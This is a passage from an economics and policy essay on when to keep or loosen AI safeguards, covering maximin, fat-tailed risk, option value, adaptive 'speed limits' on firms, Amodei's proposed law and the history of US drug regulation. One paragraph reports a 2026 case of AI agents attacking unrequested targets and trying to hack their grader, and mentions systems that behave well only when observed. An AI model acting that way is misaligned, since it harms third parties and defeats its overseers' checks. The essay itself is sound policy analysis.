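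This reply weakens his case for maximin. If experts can produce a usable probability, a policymaker can put it into the break-even formula and doesn't need a rule designed for people without one. In the example where loosening saves 600,000 lives, a 10% risk would easily justify holding the safeguard. But the survey figure covers AI as a whole, and the correct input to the formula is the smaller risk that loosening one safeguard would add.

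Rawls's second condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and someone with an incurable disease may care about those gains very much. So he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by ruling it out. Most users lose little from a filter that blocks a few dangerous requests, so it comes close to meeting the condition. A permanent ban on advanced AI doesn't come close if AI's medical promise is even partly real. A temporary pause falls between them, because most people would still get the benefits later.

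### Do tiny probabilities of ruin decide everything?

Almost any technology could conceivably lead to disaster through a long chain of accidents. If a bare possibility were enough, every policy would be based on the worst outcome anyone could imagine. Gardiner proposes counting only "realistic" threats. Sunstein sees a difficulty with this, because calling a threat unrealistic is already a rough judgement about its probability.

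That difficulty is less serious than it looks, because a decision-maker often needs only a rough judgement. Sunstein describes "bounded" uncertainty, in which experts can give a range but no probabilities within it. With 600,000 lives to gain and 8 billion at stake, the break-even risk was about 1 in 13,000. If experts agree that the added risk is between 1% and 5%, a developer should keep the safeguards, and if they put it between one in a million and one in 100,000, the developer should loosen them. The question stays open only if the range includes the break-even risk, and then a precautionary rule can break the tie.

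Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that his two Labrador retrievers also make choices that imply probabilities, for example about traffic and strangers, and still face real uncertainty. He concedes that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. Most disputes about AI safeguards probably involve wide ranges of probabilities, which is a reason to treat maximin as a last resort.

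Weak precaution supports safeguards against severe harm when they sacrifice little, even if the evidence is incomplete. Examples are testing before release, security against theft of the model, and narrow filters for biological weapons. It does not support a broad filter that blocks thousands of harmless medical questions if a narrower one would stop the same attacks. Maximin supports safeguards that sacrifice much more, including long pauses, but only if the threat of catastrophe is credible and keeping the safeguards would not risk an equally bad catastrophe.

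### How expected losses can grow without limit

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason to worry about extreme outcomes. He was writing about climate change, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among the other catastrophes his reasoning might apply to.

Larger disasters are usually less likely. When losses have no upper limit, the expected loss is finite only if the probabilities fall quickly enough as losses grow. In the invented example below, deaths double from one row to the next.

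| Deaths | Probability if it halves each time | Expected deaths added | Probability if it drops to a quarter each time | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 10 | 1 in 400 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 400 | 10 | 1 in 1,600 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | 1 in 800 | 10 | 1 in 6,400 | 1.25 |

When the probability halves from one row to the next, each row adds 10 expected deaths, so the total is infinite if the rows never end. When the probability instead drops to a quarter with each row, the total never exceeds 20. More generally, if the chance of a loss greater than *x* is *x*⁻ᵏ for every *x* above 1, the expected loss is *k*/(*k* − 1) when *k* is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

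A distribution has a fat tail when the chance of extreme outcomes falls this slowly, as a power of their size. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell-shaped normal curve, that chance falls exponentially or faster. The two can look alike in the middle. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted one of each to the same estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For warming of 10°C or more, the fat-tailed curve gave a 1.4% chance, 20,000 times the thin-tailed curve's 7 in 10 million.

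### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails arise whenever people have to learn about disasters from limited experience. If economic growth followed a normal curve and analysts knew how widely it varied, the tail would be thin. In practice they have to estimate the variation from a finite number of observations, and it might be larger than the record suggests. Averaging over the possible values of the variation produces a curve with fatter tails, called Student's *t*.

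Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that money matters more to people the less they have. If future consumption is *C*, with today's level set at 1, an extra unit is worth *C*⁻ᵅ, where α measures aversion to risk. Economists often take α to be about 2. With α at 2, someone who has lost half their consumption values an extra dollar four times as much as before, and someone who has lost 99% values it 10,000 times as much.

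Now let *z* be the size of the collapse on a logarithmic scale, so that *C* = *e*⁻ᶻ. The value of an extra unit is *e* raised to the power α*z*, which grows exponentially with *z*. Under Student's *t*, the probability of a collapse that large shrinks only like a power of *z*. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that people should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption in the worst future. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount changes the result.

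Nobody would really pay an infinite price, and Weitzman does not claim that they should. He removes the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends. The minimum depends on λ, the value of civilisation per person, measured as a multiple of that person's consumption. When α is 2, his assumptions imply that people should pay this share of their consumption to eliminate a probability *q* of the end:

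*q*λ / (1 + *q*λ)

With λ at 1,000 and a risk of 0.5%, the answer is 83%. It falls to 33% if λ is 100, which is roughly what studies of how people value their own lives suggest, and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000. The infinity is gone, but the policy now depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman later called infinity "a side show" and said the main issue was this sensitivity to the analyst's assumptions.

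### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of the costs of climate change, accepts Weitzman's mathematics but thinks its conditions are too special to overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objects first to Weitzman's original assumption that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number written as 10 followed by a million zeros. He suggests treating extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

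He also shows that a fat tail doesn't always make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero behaves like *Cᵏ*, where a lower *k* means a fatter tail. The expected value is then finite whenever α is less than *k* + 1. For example, it is finite when α = 2 and *k* = 3, but infinite when α = 3.5 and *k* = 1. Weitzman gets an infinite result for any positive α because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes a near-total collapse much more likely.

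To see which case is more realistic, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply. With *k* at about 3, α would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. The estimate of *k* was about 4.2 for all the disasters but only 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, so the tail seems to get fatter for larger falls, though the 2.4 estimate is much less certain. The record also includes only countries that survived, so it is reasonable evidence about wars and depressions but very weak evidence about human extinction.

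For AI, the infinite result fails for a simpler reason if the loss is measured in living people. At most 8 billion people can die, so the expected number of deaths can't exceed 8 billion multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. Counting future people makes the limit far larger but still finite.

Weitzman's warning about estimating that probability still applies. In the climate case, curves that agreed about ordinary outcomes gave risks of 1.4% and 7 in 10 million. Developers therefore can't conclude from a long record of minor AI incidents that the risk of a huge one is negligible. In the 600,000-life example, an added risk of 1.4% would mean holding the safeguard, and one of 7 in 10 million would mean loosening it. A developer who thought the two equally likely should use their average, about 0.7%, and hold the safeguard.

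Nordhaus also points out that the worst outcomes, however bad, should not affect the choice of policy if no available policy can prevent them. A pause by one company does little to reduce extreme risks if its rivals build the same system a month later, but better security or an enforceable agreement among developers might help.

Weitzman doubted that his theorem should govern every new technology. He asked whether applying it too literally would "freeze all progress", and recommended judging case by case. Genetically modified crops worried him less than climate change, because natural selection had already tried countless genetic combinations without producing a plant that overran the planet. AI systems can be judged the same way. If a cancer detector fails, it harms the patients who use it, and hospitals have long experience with faulty tests, so the fat-tail argument gives no reason to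 hold it back. The argument does support safeguards on systems that can act without supervision, copy themselves or design their successors, because the possible damage has no obvious limit and past experience is a poor guide.

### Which steps can be undone

Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that catastrophic and irreversible harms call for different kinds of precaution. When a harm might be catastrophic, he recommends special protection against the worst case. When it might be irreversible and regulators don't yet know how large or likely it is, he recommends giving something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. For AI, that could mean accepting a short delay to keep the ability to withdraw a model.

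Weitzman makes a similar distinction in climate policy. If the world could quickly remove carbon dioxide from the air, he writes, waiting to see how bad the damage was and then correcting course would be a sensible part of climate policy. But about 40% of the excess would remain a thousand years after emissions stopped. With AI, some safeguards can be restored after they are relaxed and others can't. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten a filter again within hours, although it can't undo harm already done. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't recall the copies people make. The case for keeping a safeguard is therefore much stronger when the alternative is publishing a dangerous model's weights than when it is loosening a filter for a small group of users.

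## The case for loosening safeguards in steps

A developer that can reverse a decision can loosen a safeguard a little, watch what happens, and then go further or go back, instead of choosing only between keeping the safeguard and removing it. People who favour this approach accept that delay leads to deaths and that some losses are permanent. They add that anyone who expects to know more next year should take that into account when deciding today.

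### The value of keeping a choice open

This idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it as wilderness. Builders can develop the land later, but they can't restore the wilderness. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner should therefore subtract the value of the lost choice from the expected benefit of building, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who treat an uncertain future as if its average outcome were certain will take irreversible steps too often, because they overlook the value of keeping the choice open, known as option value.

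A small example shows how it works. An AI model would be useful for two periods. If it is safe, it brings a benefit of 1 in each period. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it brings no benefit and a loss of 10. The expected value of releasing it now is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8

If the developer waits one period and tests reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, it will release only a safe model, and the expected value is

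0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Waiting gives up an expected benefit of 0.9 and avoids an expected loss of 1, so it is better by 0.1. The break-even formula doesn't account for this because it compares releasing now with never releasing. With a benefit of 2 and a loss of 10, release is better under that formula at any risk below 2/12, or about 17%. If waiting for a perfect test is possible, releasing now is better only at a risk below 1/11, or about 9%.

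Waiting is better only if the test misses fewer than one in ten dangerous models, though. If it missed one in ten, waiting would be worth 0.8, the same as releasing immediately. If it missed half, waiting would be worth only 0.4.

The answer reverses if people can learn about the danger only by releasing the model. After waiting one period, the developer would still face a 10% chance of danger, with only one period of benefit left. Releasing then would be worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the developer would never release. Waiting would therefore be worth nothing, while releasing now would still be worth 0.8.

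A small trial can do better than either. Suppose the developer first releases the model to a tenth of its users, which brings a tenth of the benefit or a tenth of the harm and is enough to reveal any danger. If the model proves safe, everyone gets it in the second period. The expected value is 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.89, almost as good as a perfect test in the laboratory. This is the basic argument for loosening in steps, and it depends on how people learn about the danger. Economists who have modelled AI regulation disagree about whether to slow down largely because they make different assumptions about how this learning happens.

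### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to harm society, and a sector that adopts it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the risk over time.

They find that the best path is gradual and typically convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. They also find, surprisingly, that faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more productive technology then does more harm if it proves dangerous, so there is more to gain from learning whether it is dangerous before adopting it widely.

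Firms will not follow this path on their own if others bear part of the damage. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in certain sectors.

Their key assumption is that learning about a danger takes time but doesn't require anyone to use the technology. The assumption fits dangers researchers can study in a laboratory, such as a model's ability to explain how to make a virus more infectious. It fits less well when the harm depends on how millions of people respond.

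### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. There are two periods, and in the first a planner chooses what share *x* of possible uses to allow. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner initially puts the probability of harm at μ. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period is *x*, so wider use is more informative. If no harm appears, the probability falls to

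μ(1 − *x*) / (μ(1 − *x*) + 1 − μ)

For example, if the planner starts at 20% and allows half of the possible uses without seeing any harm, the probability falls to about 11%.

When the planner can withdraw the technology, the chance to learn is a reason to move faster. With a benefit of 1 and damage of 4, a planner who could learn nothing should allow the technology only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now let the planner learn from use, and count the second period at 90% of the first. At a 30% probability of harm, full use has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But it reveals the truth, and the planner then has a 70% chance of being able to continue safely, worth 0.63. The total is positive, so the planner should go ahead. In general, if δ is the weight on the second period, full use is worthwhile when μ is below

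(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

which is about 39% here. (Gans's stated formula has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own derivation gives a plus.)

When the planner can't withdraw the technology, any use allowed in the first period continues in the second, even if the technology proves harmful. With the same numbers and a 20% probability of harm, the best choice is to allow about 69% of possible uses at first instead of all of them. If the planner puts the probability at 26%, the best choice is to allow about 47% at first, whereas without the chance to learn it would be to allow none.

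The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of use in the first period. An optimist is a planner who, before learning anything, expects the benefit to exceed the damage, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| How people learn | Use can be reversed | Use cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Allow more | Optimist allows less; pessimist may allow more |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimist allows less; pessimist makes no change |

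Gans wrote mainly about harms with recent precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. He argues that laboratory tests can miss such harms because people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but have wider effects once everybody uses it. Tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. Generative AI might discourage students at first by making it harder to assess their work, but help them later through personal tuition.

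His argument for learning by use is much weaker for catastrophes. If the damage were 10,000 times the benefit instead of four times, the highest acceptable probability of harm would fall from 39% to about 0.02%, even if the planner could withdraw the technology afterwards.

### A speed limit on firms that know more

In Gans's model, a planner controls the technology directly. In practice a firm controls it, usually knows more than the regulator, and bears only part of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, work out what rule a regulator should set in that situation.

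In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm chooses the technology's scale in each period. Scale can mean how widely people use the technology or how far the firm has developed it, and it can never fall. The firm learns by scaling up and by letting time pass, and the two can interact, since a side effect may appear only after people have used a technology for years. The regulator has some evidence of its own but doesn't know what else the firm might learn. The firm also has more to gain from expanding than society does, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

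The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or bans, and vary them with the firm's progress. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each possible rule by the worst result it could produce for society, given anything the firm might know and want, and look for the rule whose worst result is best. This resembles maximin, but the worst-case reasoning covers only what the regulator doesn't know about the firm. The regulator still assigns a probability to the technology being harmful.

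The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence, and it caps the firm at that level. The firm may do anything below the cap without paying a tax. The regulator can raise the cap after good news and holds it where it is after bad news.

In the first of the proof's two parts, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no rule can guarantee society more than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator can't improve on its own best plan.

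They then show that the speed limit always achieves at least this much. If the firm scales up to the cap, society gets exactly what the regulator planned. If the firm stops short, its reason for holding back is also good enough for society, because the firm is keener to expand than society is.

Suppose the next step would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 30 if it is harmful, and the firm receives the whole gain but bears only half of the loss. The firm will take the step if it puts the probability of harm below 40%, but the step is worthwhile for society only if that probability is below 25%. A firm that stops by itself therefore puts the probability above 40%, and at that probability stopping is also better for society. A firm that puts it at 30% will go ahead even though stopping would be better for society, and the cap limits how far it can go.

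The harder part of the proof concerns firms that hold back without bad news, only to keep their options open. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the final period to show that this restraint also leaves society at least as well off as the regulator's plan would.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's other main result is about whether the regulator will keep to its rule, which matters because a firm has little reason to respect a rule it expects the regulator to abandon. They call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well for the regulator in every case and better in some. When the number of possible technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee. Other rules can match that guarantee at the start, for example by using the same cap and paying the firm more as it approaches the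 cap. But the regulator would later want to cancel those payments, because without them the firm would stop sooner after bad news.

The theorem doesn't determine how high the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic debate. It also covers only one firm, so it can't show whether a cap is wise when a rival abroad would ignore it. And it assumes that the firm's interests differ from society's in one direction. A company that held back a useful medical model to protect sales of an older product would not be helping society by going slowly, and a cap would not make it move faster.

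### Quotas and fees

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) earlier studied a simpler case in which the firm learns only by developing the technology and the regulator learns nothing. The best rule in that case is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on development, and a hard quota at which development must stop. The fee equals what the firm would expect to gain if it learned nothing, and because extra information can only help the firm, it will always be willing to pay.

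They compare this rule to the regulatory sandboxes for financial technology that more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted by 2020. With no further tax or subsidy to distort its choice, a firm that discovers a danger stops when its own estimate of the risk justifies stopping. The quota deals with the opposite problem, a firm that remains just confident enough to continue when society would prefer it to stop.

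If the regulator can learn, it should adjust the quota as its estimate of the danger changes. The 2026 speed limit extends this by letting the cap depend on time as well as on the scale reached, so a firm may have to wait at one level before moving to the next. The newer model has no fee because it doesn't count money paid to the regulator as a gain for society.

### Amodei's proposed law

The closest practical counterpart is the plan for US legislation that Anthropic's chief executive published in November 2026. Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wants them to slow down instead, and proposes five principles for a law:

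- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test and audit the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
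- The government could block training or deployment when a model's abilities had outgrown its safety and security.

The speed limit is a waiting period. After finishing a much more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants this because AI already does part of the work of building new AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. If each model immediately helped build the next, developers might have several new generations before they understood the first.

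Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed training its next model. Amodei said the 14-day period could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The plan resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule. The agency could lengthen the wait as evidence arrived, and the power to block a model would act as a hard cap. Embedded evaluators would reduce the firm's information advantage, so the agency could set the cap more accurately. But the waiting period restricts only one use of a new model. A developer could still sell the model or continue its research with older ones, and it could avoid the wait if officials did not count an improvement as significant.

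Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of the 60- to 90-day rule in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He supposes that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In his group's model, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. He considers these delays useful but far too short, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe could take many years. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

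Amodei also wants to keep existing legal protections. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the new federal law would not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts Amodei's larger premise that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

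The value of slowing down also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show how a dangerous system might behave. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Koh and Sanguanmoo also call the 2023 proposal for a pause premature in hindsight, since developers learned a great deal by continuing. Amodei believes current models now offer so much to study that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

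### What quiet steps can teach

Loosening safeguards in steps works best when a dangerous system would soon cause visible trouble. Suppose a regulator thinks an AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous system would have a 50% chance of causing visible trouble at each step, ten steps without trouble reduce the regulator's estimate to about 1 in 9,000. If the chance at each step is only 1%, ten steps without trouble reduce the estimate only to 9.1%, and reducing it to 5% would take about 75.

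The same problem can remove most of the value of a small trial. In the two-period example, releasing the model to a tenth of users was worth 0.89 because the trial always revealed any danger that existed. If it revealed such a danger only one time in ten, it would be worth 0.08, whether or not the developer expanded the release afterwards. The trial would delay most of the benefit and provide almost no information.

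Firms may also be too reassured by a period without harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe "weak optimism", in which a firm grows slightly more confident each time nothing goes wrong and so keeps going. They show that, without a hard quota, the outcome for society can be arbitrarily bad. They think this is most likely when harm comes in rare, extreme events such as pandemics and market crashes. An adaptive cap helps only if the regulator doesn't make the same mistake and raise the cap after every uneventful month.

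Smaller incidents can provide the missing information. Amodei cites a 2026 case in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he took it as a warning that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. Such evidence is much more useful than a record of no disasters, because it shows how a failure might happen. But a catastrophe may come without a warning. A system might behave well while it is weak or under observation, and a new ability might allow a kind of harm that earlier systems could not have caused even on a small scale.

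### Steps that cannot be undone

A small step can also cause large, permanent harm, for example if one of a model's few users starts a pandemic with its help. The trial in the two-period example was worth 0.89 partly because releasing the model to a tenth of users risked only a tenth of the harm. If even a small release could cause the full loss of 10, the trial's expected value would be 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.01, slightly worse than doing nothing.

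Knowledge is hard to take back too. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat research as irreversible because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. A company can withdraw an AI model, but it can't make competitors forget that a new training method works. Use of a model can also become hard to reverse for economic reasons, for example if a hospital has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

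Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He had earlier likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he said 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

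Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule allows the regulator to stop. If the evidence showed that the next step was too dangerous, the cap would stay where it was, possibly for years. Häggström's objection is therefore mainly about whether anyone would see the danger far enough ahead. For the rule to prevent a catastrophe, a warning would have to come at least one step before it, and the wait between steps would have to be long enough for evaluators to find the warning and for someone with authority to act. If evaluators need three months to discover that a model is deceiving its developers, a 14-day wait is too short.

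## What stricter drug approval cost

No country has restricted advanced AI long enough for anyone to measure the benefits lost, but drug regulation has a much longer record. In 1962 the United States made new drugs much harder to approve, while Britain kept looser rules for almost another decade. Researchers still disagree about how many patients the American rules harmed.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

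The sedative thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 and spread to more than 40 countries before its link to birth defects became clear, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) puts the number of affected babies at about 10,000 worldwide. Many had severely deformed limbs.

The FDA had not yet approved thalidomide when news of the birth defects arrived, because Frances Kelsey, one of its medical officers, thought the testing inadequate and held up the application. But American doctors had already received more than 2.5 million tablets and had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, about 20,000 patients took the drug, and women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had ten babies with deformities.

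Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Under the previous law, a company only had to show that a drug was safe, and could sell it unless the FDA objected within 60 days. The amendments ended this automatic approval and gave the FDA control over trials in people. They also required companies to prove, through well-controlled studies, that their drugs worked.

Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted on Econlib, therefore argue that the amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy. In Regulation (2024), they cite two drug researchers who believe that thalidomide would have passed the new tests. This is plausible, because 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the birth defects. But the amendments' rules on human trials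 did address a failure in the United States, where doctors had given patients the drug without telling them it was unapproved.

### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of what the amendments cost consumers. He first estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without them. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he related the number of new drugs to earlier growth in demand, measured by such things as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He projected this relationship beyond 1962 and predicted about 41 new chemical entities (drugs based on a molecule that nobody had sold before) a year. Companies introduced about 16 a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

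The law was supposed to keep ineffective drugs off the market, so a drop in the number of new drugs could have meant it was working. Peltzman checked this against ratings by hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. He also looked at sales. If advertising had persuaded doctors to prescribe useless drugs before 1962, demand should have fallen as doctors learned from experience. But demand four years after a drug's launch was about the same as at the start, and drugs introduced after 1962 kept their sales no better than older ones. He concluded that the law had worked like an "arbitrary marketing quota", keeping out good drugs as well as bad.

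*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports Peltzman's conclusion that stricter drug approval had a net cost like a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by avoiding ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices.

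### Comparing the United States with Britain

Peltzman's method did not identify which drugs American patients lacked. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged him to name one important drug available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman refused, explaining that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate also covered drugs that companies had never developed.

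William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. He counted 77 that only Britain had and 21 that only the United States had. Another 82 reached both countries. Britain got 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States got 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in both countries in the same year.

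Wardell reports in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* that the pattern lasted through March 1979. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 51st to approve rifampin for tuberculosis. It was slow even with drugs that American companies had developed, such as the anti-inflammatory indomethacin, which was on the market in 14 other countries first.

Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence and surveyed doctors, because a longer list of drugs does not prove that patients are healthier. British doctors thought the drugs that the United States lacked were important. Most American doctors had not heard of them, but those who had generally wanted them. He found that new drugs had caused little extra harm in Britain, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

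The FDA came to accept part of his view. In 1973 its officials told Nelson's committee that Americans lacked no important drug known to be safe and effective. As Seidman points out, this was nearly true by definition, because the FDA decided which drugs met that description. A year later the head of its drug bureau acknowledged that some foreign drugs offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience.

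### How to estimate deaths from delay

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of lives a drug saves each year by the length of the delay. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a beta blocker, for preventing second heart attacks. The FDA estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. A study had shown the benefit seven months earlier, so Gieringer multiplies by seven-twelfths and estimates that the drug could have saved about 4,000 to 5,800 people during the wait.

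He then counts deaths from 1974, when the first clinical evidence for beta blockers appeared, and gets 45,000 to 70,000. Changing the start date makes the estimate 12 times as large. The higher estimate assumes the 1974 evidence was already good enough to act on, whereas the lower one starts with a study that measured the benefit.

Both figures also assume that lack of approval kept patients from treatment. An older beta blocker, propranolol, was already on sale in the United States, and doctors could legally have prescribed it to heart attack survivors. Gieringer acknowledges this, but says that doctors are usually reluctant to use a drug for an unapproved purpose. Wardell makes a similar assumption when he estimates that another beta blocker, practolol, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally.

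Gieringer also estimated how many deaths resulted from delays to new drugs as a whole. He judged that drugs introduced between 1950 and 1977 had reduced the yearly US death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people. Averaged over 27 years, new drugs lowered the rate by about a further 1.9 to 3.8 per 100,000 each year, or 3,700 to 7,600 fewer deaths in a population of 200 million. If every drug had arrived a year late, that many more people would have died each year, or 37,000 to 76,000 per decade. Allowing for review times of 8 to 19 months, and for doubt about whether to include tuberculosis drugs, he estimates that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

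This calculation assumes that a year's delay in approval postpones all of a drug's later benefits by a year. That assumption can hold even if doctors are slow to adopt the drug. Suppose a drug saves 100 lives in its first year, 200 in its second, and so on up to 1,000 in its tenth and every later year. With a one-year delay, it saves 100 fewer lives in each of the first ten years, or 1,000 fewer in all. The total loss would be the same if everyone had started taking the drug as soon as it was approved.

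The assumption fails if something other than approval determines when patients start treatment. Drugs for high blood pressure, which also prevent strokes, account for about three-quarters of the lives in Gieringer's total. Only 12% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control in the early 1960s, years after the first drugs came out. The share reached 45% or more only after a public education campaign in the early 1970s. If the campaign was what led patients to start treatment, approving the drugs a year earlier would have saved few lives.

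Most of the drugs behind the total also reached the market before 1962, when FDA delays were short. The estimate therefore projects how many deaths long delays would cause if later drugs were equally good, and is not a count of people who died. It may also understate the harm, because it leaves out non-fatal illness and drugs that companies abandoned. The order of magnitude is plausible for a period with many life-saving drugs, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

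### What else could explain the decline

The number of new drugs began to fall before the amendments took effect, and it fell in other countries too. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide had made doctors and drug companies more cautious, which would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Others thought that researchers had already found the easy drugs, or that better science had made safety testing more expensive. Peltzman's method can't separate these causes from the law, because it attributes the whole gap between the predicted and actual number of new drugs to the law.

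*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of regulation from other causes of the decline in new drugs. British companies had the same science and faced the same fears after thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research fell by a factor of about six in the United States and about three in Britain. If everything except regulation affected both countries equally, regulation roughly doubled the research cost of each new American drug.

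Their more detailed estimates range from 1.8 to 2.3 times, which is more than a third of the total increase in cost. They expect this to be an underestimate, because Britain also tightened its rules somewhat in 1963 and British companies developed drugs partly for the American market. The British baseline is weak because it comes from only two years of data, but the next few years support their conclusion. Once Britain began requiring proof of efficacy, its research productivity fell by 58%, compared with 26% in the United States.

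This evidence lowers Peltzman's estimate but does not overturn it. If the amendments caused only a third of the losses he attributed to them, they still cost consumers about $117 million to $150 million a year, compared with savings of $100 million. The net cost would then be so small that a modest error in the estimated benefits could reverse it.

### Were the lost drugs important?

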